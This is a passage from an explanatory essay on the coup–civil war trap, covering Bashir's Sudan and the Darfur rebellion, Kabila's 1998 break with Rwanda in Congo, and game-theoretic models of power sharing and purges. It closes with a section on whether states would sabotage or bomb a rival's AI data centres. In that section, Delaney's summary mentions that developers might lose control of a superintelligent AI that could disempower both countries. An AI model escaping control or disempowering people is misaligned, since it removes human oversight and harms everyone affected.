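The purge that followed fits Roessler's theory better. Turabi founded a new party in 2000, and Bashir's group feared that his followers inside the state would help him return. That May, an anonymous *Black Book* appeared in mosques around Khartoum and, apparently, on desks in the presidential palace. It described how three ethnic groups from the north had dominated Sudan's cabinets since independence. It was dedicated to Daud Bolad, an Islamist from Darfur who had led a revolt there in 1991. To Bashir's group, the book looked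 like evidence that Turabi and the Darfurians were working together and had people inside the palace.

Many prominent Islamists from the Zaghawa, a non-Arab people of Darfur, sided with Turabi. The government offered them rewards to come back and asked Déby, who was himself Zaghawa, to help. Déby phoned one man as many as five times. When this failed, officials began to treat the Zaghawa in general as Turabi's supporters, removing them from sensitive posts in the army, police and security services or moving them to other parts of the country. Sayeed al-Khateeb, who had been on Bashir's side in the dispute, told Roessler that the government assumed the Arab tribes would support it and the African tribes would support Turabi. He thought it had overestimated the threat from Turabi.

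Bashir's group now depended more on Arab camel herders in northern Darfur, who were rivals of the Zaghawa. In January 2000 the government appointed one of them, Abdullah Safi al-Nur, as governor of North Darfur. Herders drove their animals onto Fur farms, and a militia led by Musa Hilal became more aggressive. An official who asked the governor to stop the attacks received no help and was soon working in another part of Sudan. Fur and Zaghawa villagers formed self-defence groups, some of which joined forces in 2001 and became the Sudan Liberation Army.

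Roessler compares this rebellion with Bolad's revolt ten years earlier to show what the government had lost through the purge. Bolad, who was Fur, entered Darfur with southern rebels and expected thousands of Fur to join him. But the Islamic movement still had many Fur members, who persuaded their communities to stay out of the revolt and told the government what he was doing. One of them handed him over to the security services, and the revolt collapsed.

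During an offensive that began in December 2002, the government armed some Fur militias, hoping that the Fur would take its side as they had against Bolad. Instead, the militias joined the rebels and gave them the weapons. Meanwhile, about 300 fighters had moved north into Zaghawa territory, where the government had almost no informants left. A Sudanese general said, "we didn't realize so many were there". A few Zaghawa who had stayed in the ruling party warned that the rebels were strong, but the government preferred to believe its Arab allies, who said it could crush the rebels in a few weeks. It was also reluctant to negotiate because it believed Turabi was behind the rebellion.

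In April 2003 the army sent tanks against a rebel base in the hills. Some of the rebels slipped away to the city of El Fasher, where they attacked the airport and disabled the government's aircraft. Bashir's government responded by relying heavily on Arab militias, which joined the army in devastating the villages of Darfur. Roessler estimates that hundreds of thousands died. Bashir remained in power until 2019, when his own generals removed him during mass protests.

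The comparison has limits, some of which are clear from Roessler's account. Bolad came with an army from the south, and many Fur feared that supporting it would bring reprisals. He also had to cross areas whose Arab inhabitants favoured the government. By contrast, the rebels in 2002 were local people whose villages were already under attack. The government had also turned against the Fur well before its split with Turabi. In the 1990s it divided their homeland among three new states and gave some of their land to Arab groups. The purge of 2000 helps explain why Khartoum handled the rebellion so badly, but some of the grievances that led to the rebellion were older than the purge.

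The interviews show what officials thought they were preventing, which statistics on exclusion cannot do. Roessler spent more than 14 months in Sudan in 2005 and 2006 and carried out hundreds of interviews. The war was notorious by then, so officials had good reason to describe the purge as self-defence. Al-Khateeb's remark is more convincing because it was unflattering to his own side.

### Congo in 1998

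In May 1997 an alliance of rebels and foreign armies overthrew Mobutu Sese Seko, who had ruled Congo for 32 years. Laurent-Désiré Kabila, the rebellion's official leader, became president, but a Rwandan officer, James Kabarebe, had directed the fighting. Kabarebe became chief of staff of the Congolese army, so the army's chief had closer ties to Rwanda's government than to Kabila.

*How a Dispute Between Comrades in Congo Sparked Africa's Deadliest War*, an extract from a book by Roessler and Harry Verhoeven reprinted by Wondo Omanyundu (2017), describes the break between the two men. Kabila depended on a network of supporters from his home region, Katanga. On the other side were Congolese Tutsi and a battalion of elite Rwandan troops stationed in the capital, Kinshasa. The two men argued about how to reorganise the army and how to stop insurgents from crossing into Rwanda. Relations became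 so bad that guards often searched people for weapons at cabinet meetings.

Kabila dismissed Kabarebe in mid-July 1998 and then spent a week in Cuba. While he was away, a rumour spread that Kabarebe planned to shoot down his plane when he returned. The rumour was frightening because Rwanda's president had been killed that way four years earlier. Kabila cut the visit short. On 27 July Kabarebe drove to the palace, apparently to deny the rumour and change Kabila's mind, but he brought heavily armed guards, which can't have reassured Kabila.

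Near midnight, state television announced the end of the Rwandan military presence and gave foreign troops 48 hours to leave. Kabila had consulted only a few advisers. African Arguments' *Africa's Great War Internal Dynamics* (2011) describes the order as a hasty move meant to catch the Rwandans off guard. Secrecy made sense if Kabila feared a coup, since a warning would have given Kabarebe time to carry one out.

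Kabarebe left the next morning and helped plan an invasion as soon as he reached Rwanda. On 2 August the army's best brigade, which was loyal to him, mutinied in the east. He then flew troops in civilian planes to Kitona, near the Atlantic coast and almost 2,000 kilometres from Rwanda, and advanced on Kinshasa from there. Kabila fled to Katanga. Angolan and Zimbabwean forces saved his government at the last minute, but his enemies went on to take much of the east and north. Estimates of deaths from the war, disease and hunger vary widely, and the book gives a range of three and a half to six million.

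Congo supports the theory's account of how partners come to fear each other, but it fits less well with the claim that a ruler prefers civil war because it begins slowly and far away. Kabila's former allies nearly captured the capital within weeks, and he survived only because other countries intervened. He may have underestimated his former allies, or he may have thought they would kill him if he waited. Although he survived their attack, one of his bodyguards shot him dead in January 2001.

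The case also differs from most purges because a state backed the excluded ally. Kabarebe still had his army after he was dismissed, since most of it was in Rwanda, and the Rwandan government had its own reason to fight as long as insurgents were attacking it from Congo. So this was partly a war between states that had lost a way of managing their dispute. According to Bleck, it is a typical case in Roessler's data of a break between former co-conspirators, but its international side makes it unusual among African civil wars.

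In *Why Comrades Go to War*, Roessler and Verhoeven blame the collapse on the way the allies had won. The allies had put fighting ahead of building institutions that could settle disputes, divide the rewards and reconcile different views of what the revolution was for. Once in office, they had no trusted way to handle disagreements, and misunderstandings became dangerous. The book draws on fieldwork in six countries and hundreds of interviews with participants.

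Interviewing both sides is especially useful for studying a security dilemma, because each side knows its own fears but can only guess at the other's plans. The interviews can show that Kabila had reasons to expect an attack and that Kabarebe's side considered his fears groundless. They can't establish whether Kabarebe would eventually have removed Kabila, which Kabarebe himself may not have known in July 1998.

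### Other reasons to exclude a group

A ruler might exclude other groups to divide the rewards of office among fewer people. If he needs the support of only half the country, he can reward his supporters more by giving the other half nothing. This could also explain why rulers turn on the allies who helped them win, since those allies probably expect the largest shares.

The Sudanese government's behaviour is hard to reconcile with this explanation. It offered Turabi's followers ministries and other benefits to stay, and began arresting them after they refused. A ruler trying to save money would have been glad to see them go. In Congo, mineral profits may help explain why foreign armies stayed for years, but Kabila ended the partnership when he and the Rwandans still had much to gain from it.

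Still, greed and fear can be difficult to separate. In Hendrix's summary of Roessler's theory, dividing rewards can help cause coups, because each new group in government leaves less for those already there, some of whom may then decide to take over. A ruler who shuts out newcomers for this reason is protecting both his supporters' incomes and himself from a coup.

Nationalism offers a different explanation. Where people believe a state should belong to a particular nation, a ruler may favour his own group because he and his supporters think it deserves to govern. In *Why Do Ethnic Groups Rebel?*, Cederman, Wimmer and Min criticise earlier research on civil war for largely ignoring nationalism and the state. They found that groups excluded from power were more likely to rebel, especially if they had lost it recently. In a related study of all independent states since 1945, Wimmer, Cederman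 and Min found that ethnic politics predicted civil war about as well as the level of economic development did, but that ethnic diversity alone did not make conflict more likely.

These findings do more to explain why excluded groups rebel than why rulers exclude them. They are also compatible with Roessler's theory, which predicts that groups will be most dangerous just after a purge. Wimmer and colleagues also found that violent infighting among elites became more likely when many of them shared power, which supports the other side of the trade-off.

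Prejudice clearly mattered in Sudan. During fighting in western Darfur in the 1990s, Bashir reportedly told a non-Arab governor who belonged to the Islamic movement, "You Africans are not reliable". The northern dominance described in the *Black Book* went back to independence, so a quarrel in 1999 cannot have caused it. But many Zaghawa had served the government for years despite this prejudice. Prejudice helps explain why suspicion fell on them after the split, but the government purged them at that time because of the struggle with Turabi.

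Another explanation, which Jack Paine proposed in *Ethnic Violence in Africa* (2019), is that ethnic divisions became more political in countries where one group had had its own state before colonisation. Between independence and 1989, ethnic groups in these countries took part in both coups and civil wars more often than groups elsewhere in Africa. Paine combines this history with the trade-off between coups and civil wars, which helps explain where the trap is most severe. His explanation is less useful for predicting which group a ruler will exclude. For example, the Fur had ruled a powerful sultanate in Darfur, but in 2000 Bashir's government was more afraid of the Zaghawa, who had only had small chiefdoms.

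## When rulers share power despite the risk of a coup

Some rulers keep dangerous rivals in government despite the risk of a coup. Ghana and Benin went through repeated coups without a civil war, which Roessler's early work on the coup–civil war trap did not explain. He and David Ohls later studied why rulers in some weak states share power while others under similar pressure do not.

### When both sides could come back

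Roessler and Ohls (2018), in *Self-Enforcing Power Sharing in Weak States*, argue that power sharing lasts only when the ruling group and its rival could each credibly threaten to retake the state if excluded from it. Excluding a strong rival is so dangerous that the ruler reluctantly shares power and accepts a higher risk of a coup. The ruler's own group must also be strong, so that a rival who seized full control would face a rebellion by the people he had removed. These threats can restrain both sides even without reliable courts or foreign peacekeepers.

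Strength here means the ability to bring force to the capital, which is greatest for large groups that live nearby. A small group in distant mountains might fight for decades without threatening the capital, so the ruler has less reason to offer it a share of government.

The table below applies this reasoning to all four combinations, using invented risks. Half of coup attempts succeed. A rival in government attempts a coup in 10% of years if the ruling group is strong enough to fight back afterwards, and in 20% if it is weak. An excluded rival attempts a coup in only 2% of years but may rebel instead. Strong excluded rivals rebel in 8% of years and win 70% of their wars, while weak ones rebel in 2% of years and win 20%. For simplicity, rivals in government never rebel.

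| Ruling group | Rival | Yearly risk of overthrow if the rival is included | Yearly risk if the rival is excluded | Ruler's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Strong | 5.0% | 6.6% | shares |
| Weak | Strong | 10.0% | 6.6% | excludes |
| Strong | Weak | 5.0% | 1.4% | excludes |
| Weak | Weak | 10.0% | 1.4% | excludes |

A ruler is safer keeping a weak rival out of the government, whether or not his own group is strong. He is worst off when his group is weak and his rival is strong. He then excludes the rival because a coup would be even more likely than defeat in a civil war, but he still runs a high risk of losing power. Congo in 1998 looks much like this, since Kabila had little support beyond his Katangan network.

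Roessler and Ohls's evidence comes mainly from weak states in sub-Saharan Africa. According to Bleck, it shows more power sharing, fewer rebellions and a higher risk of coups where both the government and its challengers are strong. Poverty or general disorder probably wouldn't explain this combination, because either would tend to make both coups and rebellions more common.

Benin, then called Dahomey, briefly had such an arrangement. After a disputed election in 1970, three leaders with support in different regions agreed to take turns as president for two years each. The first handed over power on time in May 1972. An army officer, Mathieu Kérékou, overthrew the second that October, but no civil war followed.

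This theory explains differences between countries better than it explains the timing of a split. The size and location of ethnic groups change slowly, but coalitions can break up within months. Many Zaghawa served Bashir's government in the 1990s, and it turned against them in 2000, though they lived no further from Khartoum than before.

### What makes a deal hold

Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, use the term "power sharing" only for deals that divide the benefits of office and also give the ruler something to lose by breaking them. Much of what governments hand out does not meet this definition. Saudi Arabia, for instance, gives its citizens well-paid public jobs in return for staying out of politics, but the jobs give them no means of stopping the government from later cutting their pay.

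Institutions can provide that protection. After 1688 the English Parliament approved spending for only one year at a time. If it refused to approve more, the previous year's budget did not carry over, so the Crown had to keep returning to Parliament. Courts can also make breaking a deal more damaging for a ruler. The Democratic Party kept control of the American South for decades by suppressing votes, but it could not risk defying the Supreme Court's 1944 decision striking down whites-only primaries.

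A ruler whose country has weak institutions cannot credibly promise to share power, even if he wants to. He can promise a legislature or an election, but everyone knows he could easily close the legislature or rig the election. In 2019 Sudan's military promised to hold elections within 39 months, and in 2022 it was still in power. In Powell's 2021 model, the ruler can sign a deal and then try to stop it from taking effect. If he is likely enough to succeed, the challenger will not sign.

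Rulers may also hesitate to share power because institutions are too strong. A small concession can give the opposition enough influence to win larger ones later. Meng and colleagues describe work by Fearon and Francois on elites who allow elections under a constitution that protects their privileges. The threat of a coup deters the new government from changing the constitution, but the threat fades as the old elite loses its contacts in the army. An elite that expects this may refuse to hold elections at all.

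Where institutions are weak, a rival needs a force of his own to protect his share of power, such as an army command or the defence ministry. A peace agreement can also let rebels keep their weapons or join the army as a group. In Iraq, the Kurds' Peshmerga militia made it harder for Baghdad to take back the autonomy it had granted them. But after the wars of 1991 and 2003 weakened the central government, the Peshmerga helped the Kurds break away from it in practice.

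Sharing power therefore makes a ruler safer only if his promises become more believable faster than his rival becomes more dangerous. Roessler thinks African rulers could seldom make believable promises. Meng's own research suggests that some institutions did protect rulers' rivals, and that sharing power therefore made regimes more stable.

Meng and colleagues set three conditions for a ruler to share power:

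- The challenger must be able to punish him for refusing.
- The challenger must prefer keeping the deal to overthrowing him.
- The ruler must prefer life under the deal to the conflict it would prevent.

Cameroon's first president, Ahmadou Ahidjo, took office with little support and had to share power to avoid a coup. Félix Houphouët-Boigny of Côte d'Ivoire was a popular independence leader and faced no such pressure. Nonviolent threats can also lead rulers to share power. Medieval merchants could hide their wealth from the king, so many monarchs gave towns representation in parliament in return for taxes on trade.

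The last condition can fail even if sharing power would guarantee that the ruler stays in office. If sharing power would require him to give up most of the revenue, he may prefer to keep nearly all of it for ten years and then risk a revolution.

### When sharing makes the rival too strong

In *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing*, Paine (2024) studied a ruler who, like the elite in Acemoglu and Robinson's model, faces an opposition that can threaten to revolt only in some years. The ruler can buy off the opposition one year at a time or guarantee it a permanent share of revenue. The guarantee also gives the opposition posts or troops, which make a later revolt more likely to succeed.

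Suppose the opposition can threaten a revolt one year in ten, a revolt has a 40% chance of success and would permanently destroy 20% of revenue, and the discount factor δ is 0.9. Revolting is then worth 0.32 of revenue a year to the opposition. Receiving all revenue in each year when it could revolt, and nothing in other years, would be worth only 0.19. The opposition will therefore revolt unless the ruler gives it something permanent instead of temporary payments.

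The ruler has to satisfy the opposition at its new strength. If the guarantee raises the opposition's chance of success to 50%, a later revolt would be worth 0.40 to it. The ruler would have to guarantee the opposition about 26% of revenue every year and also hand over the rest in years when it could revolt. He would still keep 0.60 on average, more than the 0.48 he expects from fighting now.

| Chance that a revolt succeeds after sharing | Ruler's average share under the deal | Ruler's expected share from a revolt now | Ruler's choice |
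|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.48 | shares |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.48 | may delay and risk a revolt |
| 70% | 0.44 | 0.48 | refuses, and the opposition revolts |

The ruler refuses to share power if doing so would raise the opposition's chance by more than 25 percentage points. A very patient declining state starts a preventive war at the same threshold when fighting destroys 20% of the prize. Here, though, the ruler's own concession would cause the shift.

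The opposition now has a commitment problem too. If its chance would rise to 70%, both sides would still be better off if the opposition took 0.40 and left the ruler 0.60. But once it had its new posts, it could demand 0.56, so the ruler would not believe a promise to ask for less.

At 60%, the opposition would accept a single year's payment and wait if it were certain that the ruler would share power the next time it threatened a revolt. But if the ruler knew that the opposition would always wait, he would never need to share power. In Paine's model, both sides therefore act unpredictably, and sometimes the ruler puts off sharing and the opposition revolts.

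Chad is an example of what rulers fear. A 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice presidency and the defence ministry among the three main armed groups, and called for their forces to merge. Before they merged, the defence minister attacked the government with his own troops, and he had won by 1982.

So far the ruler has been unable to cancel the guarantee, but Paine also studied what happens if the ruler sometimes can. Suppose the ruler can cancel in 60% of the years when the opposition poses no threat. Even a promise of all the revenue is then worth only about 0.28 to the opposition, so it prefers to revolt, which is worth 0.32. Now suppose the opposition controls some army units, which raise its chance of winning a revolt to 50% but let the ruler cancel in only 20% of those years. The same promise is then worth 0.54 and a revolt 0.40, so a deal becomes possible. Giving a rival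 soldiers can therefore prevent a war if they are more useful for defending the rival's share than for taking the ruler's.

A shared enemy can also make it safer to include rivals. *The Dictator's Power‐Sharing Dilemma* (2020) considers rulers who need a larger army to control the public but may create new plotters by bringing more elite groups into the army. This danger disappears if the public is a serious threat and those groups fear popular rule more than they dislike the ruler. Malaysian business elites, for example, feared a communist takeover.

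### Broad coalitions and rebel governments

Evidence from outside Africa is less clear about whether including rivals makes coups more likely, as the trap implies. In *Power-Sharing Coalitions and Ethnic Armed Conflict*, Bormann and Steinwand argue that leaders are often unsure how many members of a group would follow its radicals into violence, and that the less sure leaders are, the larger the coalitions they form, even though this leaves less for each coalition member. Using data on 137 states from 1946 to 2013, Bormann and Steinwand found that including the more dangerous, internally divided groups reduced ethnic armed conflict and had a negligible effect on coups.

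If this is right, many rulers face an easier choice than Roessler's theory implies. One possible reason for the difference is that divided groups find it hard to organise a coup. Another is that sharing power removes reasons for a coup but also makes one easier, so the average effect could be close to zero even if the risk rose in some countries and fell in others.

The effect of power sharing on rebellion is hard to measure because governments do not choose their partners at random. Suppose dangerous groups rebel in 8% of years if excluded and 4% if included, while harmless groups rebel in 2% of years when excluded. If a government includes only the dangerous groups, groups inside the coalition will rebel twice as often as those outside it, even though sharing power has halved the risk from the dangerous groups. *Executive Power Sharing in the Face of Civil War* addresses this problem with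 a model of how the level of threat affects a government's decision to share power. Bormann and Steinwand also tried to correct for it, and found that power sharing then appeared to reduce conflict even more.

Governments founded by victorious rebels are another puzzle because their leaders share power with commanders who have just shown they can overthrow a government. Meng and Paine found in a 2022 study of African regimes that these governments last unusually long. Rebel leaders have to delegate authority during a long war, so they learn which commanders they can trust. They often give those commanders important posts afterwards, such as the defence ministry. Many of these movements also built a party before taking power. Such a party can restrain its leader better than one he creates in office, because its existence does not depend on him. Frelimo, which fought Portuguese rule in Mozambique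 for about ten years, governed the country for decades after independence in 1975.

The alliance that overthrew Mobutu in Congo had fought for only about seven months, and it soon broke up. This fits the idea that a long war builds trust. But movements that survive long wars may have been more united from the start, and a movement that wins outright often has few strong opponents left. Either could make a rebel government last whether or not it shares power.

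### Purges when the army is weak

Roessler's theory implies that purges happen when a ruler most fears a coup, which is also when a purge is most likely to provoke one. In 1971 Uganda's president, Milton Obote, tried to weaken his army commander, Idi Amin, and Amin overthrew him. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, argues that rulers do better to wait to purge until a coup would probably fail.

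In Sudduth's model, a purge takes time to weaken the officers, so they can still respond with an immediate coup. If a coup would succeed with probability 0.2 this year but 0.5 next year, the ruler can remove enough officers to reduce next year's chance to 0.2. The remaining officers are no worse off waiting than attacking now, so they accept the purge. If a coup destroys 20% of the prize, the share of it that the ruler has to give them next year falls from 0.40 to 0.16. But if the chance is 0.6 this year and would fall to 0.5 next year without a purge, even a small purge gives the officers another reason to attempt a coup now.

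Officers are often least able to challenge a ruler just after he has taken power in a coup. The coup has shown that many armed people support him, so a challenger cannot count on finding allies. The ruler's advantage fades as people become less sure whom the army still supports. A few months after Gaafar Nimeiry seized power in Sudan in 1969, he dismissed three officers from the group behind his coup. One of them later organised a coup against him, but other units refused to join and it failed.

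Sudduth tested this with data on 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. The data cover purges of officers and of the civilians in charge of the security forces, but not dismissals for reasons such as incompetence. They record purges in 320 of 3,200 years of rule. Leaders who had come to power through a coup were most likely to purge early in their tenure, and leaders in general were more likely to purge when the risk of a coup was low.

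Rulers who purge may still be afraid of their officers. In Sudduth's model, they purge officers while the officers are weak because they will be more dangerous later. Such a purge is preventive rather than preemptive. A ruler's allies may therefore be in the most danger just after they have helped him win, when he seems to owe them the most.

Roessler also found that rulers tend to turn on the people who helped them take power, so this pattern fits both explanations. The better test is whether the risk of a coup was rising or falling just before the purge, but this is hard to measure. Coups may be rare early in a ruler's tenure partly because he has already removed the people who would have attempted them. Some rulers also misjudge when they can safely carry out a purge. In 1999 Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed the army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad.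 The army refused to obey Musharraf's replacement and arrested Sharif within 17 hours.

Each account probably fits some purges. Bashir moved against Turabi while he still controlled the army, but Kabila seems to have feared for his life when he expelled the Rwandans. In *Brothers in Arms No Longer*, Goldring and Matthews (2023) argue that a new ruler weighs the costs and benefits of each choice when deciding which officers to remove. An officer with many loyal troops might be the one the ruler most wants to remove but also the most dangerous to dismiss.

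### Limits on leaders and guaranteed seats

Democratic governments, too, may use their time in office to weaken their rivals, and the losers may turn to force. *Powersharing and Democratic Survival* (Graham, Miller and Strøm, 2016) cites a finding that half of democratic breakdowns between 1950 and 2004 were military coups, and another 38% were seizures of power by elected leaders.

Researchers compared 19 power-sharing institutions in 180 countries from 1975 to 2010 and sorted them into three types. Inclusive institutions guarantee groups a place in central government, through reserved seats or a required coalition. Dispersive ones give power to regions. Constraining ones limit what any leader can do, for example through independent judges, protection for religious minorities or a ban on serving officers in the legislature.

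| Type of institution | Effect on democracy after a recent civil conflict | Effect without a recent conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Guaranteed places in government | helps it survive | no systematic effect |
| Power for regions | makes it less stable | no systematic effect |
| Limits on leaders | helps it survive | helps it survive |

Limits on government power make defeat less frightening. The faction in the earlier example, with a 60% chance of seizing power, would accept defeat only if it had at least a 36% chance of winning each later election. If courts protected its property and freedom well enough to raise its benefits in opposition from 0.1 to 0.3 per period, a 17% chance would be enough. South Africa's 1996 constitution protected property and let judges overturn laws, so white South Africans and business owners had less to fear from a government they could not expect to defeat.

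Reserved seats protect only the groups that negotiators named in advance. Lebanon reserves its presidency for a Maronite Christian and the office of prime minister for a Sunni Muslim, however people vote. Such rules reassure established leaders but make it harder for voters to remove them and for new parties to compete. Regional governments carry a different risk, because they can give a group the officials and money it needs to secede. Graham and colleagues note that of 11 federations organised along ethnic lines, only four were still united in 2005.

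Graham and colleagues' data mostly record formal rules, which governments may ignore. Singapore scores highly for limits on leaders, although the same party has governed it since 1959. Countries may also adopt strong limits because their politicians already trust each other, which would make the limits look more effective than they are. The researchers tried to correct for this statistically, and the result held. It also held in poor countries and in countries with deep ethnic divisions, where such trust is less likely.

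Meng and colleagues warn that a dominant faction may abolish a rule that reduces its influence. This may be why guaranteed posts in the government and army are useful after a civil war. Former enemies have little reason to trust a new court, but a group with its own ministers and officers can detect a threat early and has some means of resisting it.

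## Whether states would attack to stop a rival's AI

A state has no ministers or officers inside a rival's government to protect its interests, so if it expects to fall far behind, it may have to choose between attacking early and accepting whatever the rival later demands. Since 2025, researchers have argued over whether advanced AI could put the United States or China in this position. Most write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or surpasses people at most intellectual work, or about superintelligence, which would be far more capable than people.

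### Threats to sabotage a rival's AI

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make the best-known case that states might attack. They expect great powers to fear for their survival if a rival is about to build superintelligence alone. According to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, they forecast that these powers will launch cyberattacks on the data centres where the rival trains its AI, and may bomb the computers and the power supply.

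Hendrycks and his co-authors call this mutual assured AI malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. They think it already describes relations between the leading AI powers, and that governments should try to make it more stable. If the threat is credible, no state will bid for dominance and nobody will have to carry the threat out. For the same reason, a visible arms programme need not lead to war.

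The threat matters because of a commitment problem. Delaney finds it hard to imagine anything Washington could say or do in advance that would bind it after it gained a decisive strategic advantage, since foreign pressure would no longer work. He also describes a danger that no promise of restraint could remove, which is that American developers might lose control of a superintelligent AI and it might disempower both countries. China would therefore have a reason to stop the project even if it trusted the American government completely. Rendall and colleagues list loss of control as one of three risks of an AI race, along with losing the race and starting a war. They do not think China is yet determined to race to superintelligence.

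Delaney splits the forecast into three claims and gives each a rough probability. He sees a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence. If so, he sees a 60% chance that Chinese attacks will delay American AI by at least six months. If that happens, he sees a 60% chance that Washington will back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold. The first two give an implied 42% chance of serious sabotage, whether or not Washington backs down. Delaney thinks cyberattacks and covert damage are much more likely than missile strikes, so 42% is not his estimate of the chance of war.

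### Whether nuclear weapons would still protect the weaker state

*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a collection of essays from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania that differ on how dangerous such a race would be. Fearon, one of the contributors, doubts that being first to AGI would give a state a decisive military advantage over a rival with nuclear weapons.

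Fearon argues that this would require AI to make possible either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or a near-perfect defence against them. A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers and bombers at about the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse them under real conditions, so even a very capable AI could not predict with much confidence whether the strike would work. The target could also deploy decoys and cut its command systems off from outside networks. If the rival built an excellent missile shield, the target could smuggle small bombs into the rival's cities instead.

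Fearon concludes that even enormous economic growth from AI would not let one nuclear power conquer another. North Korea has about 2% of China's population and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker state can therefore hold its ground if it cares more about the outcome.

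In the bargaining model, nuclear weapons make attacking now very damaging for a declining state, and they limit what its rival can demand later. If the declining state has a 60% chance of winning a war today and the war would destroy 60% of the prize, fighting now is worth 0.24 of the prize to it. The table below uses a discount factor of 0.95 and assumes that AI will later make the rival certain to win.

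| After the shift | Most the rival can insist on | Fighting now | Waiting, at most | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| War would still destroy 60% of the prize | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.62 | waits |
| AI has removed the danger of retaliation | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.05 | fights |

The declining state can tolerate even a very large shift in power if it expects its nuclear weapons to keep protecting it. If it expects to lose that protection, it would fight now even if the war destroyed 90% of the prize. With the numbers in the table, it attacks once it believes there is more than a two-thirds chance that AI will remove the danger of retaliation.

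The figure of 0.62 rests on the assumption that the weaker state can make its rival offer concessions in exchange for peace. If the rival sets the terms, the weaker state keeps only what it is willing to run nuclear risks to protect, as in Fearon's auction.

Fearon accepts that AI could help a state take territory from a country without nuclear weapons, or take less important territory from a nuclear power. For example, China might use better targeting to disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan. He also expects states to respond with new weapons and postures if AI seems to threaten their deterrents, and those responses could themselves be dangerous.

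Rendall and colleagues reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike might still make states quick to attack in a crisis. Fearon largely agrees. He thinks a planned first strike is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other will attack first, which could lead to a preemptive rather than a preventive war.

### What an attack could achieve

An attack helps the declining state only if it stops or delays the shift in power. A RAND researcher argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Governments would also struggle to know how far a rival's AI had advanced, and they would have no obvious threshold for attacking.

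Delaney thinks these obstacles are real but not decisive. Developers keep much of their computing power in a few places, which makes it fairly easy to sabotage. An unclear threshold can also deter. Russia does not know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably take more risks if it knew that no incursion would.

Sabotage can be worthwhile even if it only delays a shift in power. In the running example, a war would destroy 20% of the prize, and the rival's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.8. The declining side can keep 0.68 of each year's benefits before the shift and 0.36 afterwards, so a year's delay is worth about a third of a year's benefits. But if the saboteur would lose ten years' benefits in a war, a risk of escalation of just over 3% would cancel the gain.

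Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, explains why small attacks are hard to prevent. Governments would know who had fired missiles at a data centre, but an attacker might hope to hide its part in a cyberattack or an act of sabotage. Threats of retaliation are therefore less effective against these covert attacks. Attacks that take few resources are also worth trying even if they will probably fail. However, attacks small enough to hide may do little damage.

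*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) uses game theory to study this kind of rivalry. In its simplest model, the United States and China would have the fastest economic growth if they cooperated, but each does better by sabotaging the other, regardless of what its rival does. Root then adds weapons that could upset the balance, repeated rounds and the possibility of preemptive strikes, each of which makes the rivalry less stable. Cooperation becomes possible when he adds dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control. These results depend on the payoffs Root chose, so they show how mutual sabotage could make sense to both governments, but not how likely it is.

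In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. Because these attacks were part of a wider war, they are weak evidence of whether a state would start a war to stop a rival's AI. But some American analysts want their government to consider attacking for that purpose. In *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, Jacob Stokes recommends considering military strikes on Chinese data centres if a surprise breakthrough brings China close to AGI first.

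### Preventing a monopoly and keeping one

RAND researchers have applied the theory of preventive war to AI most directly. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) analysed three scenarios in which pressure for preventive action might lead to war. They concluded that war is unlikely, but that a state is more likely to start a preventive war to keep a monopoly on AGI than to stop a rival from getting one. A revised version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, makes the same comparison for preventive attacks in general.

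Burdette and Demelash's framework, quoted in *Import AI 430* (Clark 2025), has four variables: the nature of the expected shift in power, how well an attack would work, its costs, and how inevitable conflict with the rival seems. The last covers both a later war and excessive demands from a stronger rival, so it includes Fearon's point that a declining state may fear a bad peace. Burdette and Demelash think an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state's lead to last.

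Several researchers doubt that a lead would last. Delaney notes that China might steal American models or catch up quickly in other ways, although its shortage of computing power might stop it from making full use of them. Vaynman and Volpe, who also wrote for the RAND collection, expect the major powers to reach each milestone at nearly the same time. They add that a state with a temporary lead would be unsure how large that lead was, and so would have less reason to try anything dramatic.

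A temporary lead gives the declining state less reason to attack. In the running example, fighting is worth 0.48 to that state. If the rival's gain disappears peacefully after five periods, waiting is worth up to about 0.63, so the declining state waits.

But a leader that expects its advantage to disappear also has a reason to attack preventively. At its peak, it has a 0.8 chance of winning, so attacking is worth 0.64. Waiting until its chance falls back to 0.4 is worth at most 0.54, so the leader attacks. This fits Burdette and Demelash's finding that states are more likely to fight to keep a monopoly. If the weaker state foresees the attack, however, it again has a reason to attack first.

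The two states may also differ in how much they know. Before anyone has AGI, a state that wants to prevent a monopoly has to rely on a forecast of what the technology will do, whereas a state that already has AGI can test it and may be far more confident in an attack. Even so, the advantage may not justify a war. The United States had the only nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 but did not try to keep its monopoly by attacking the Soviet Union.

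### Speed and uncertainty

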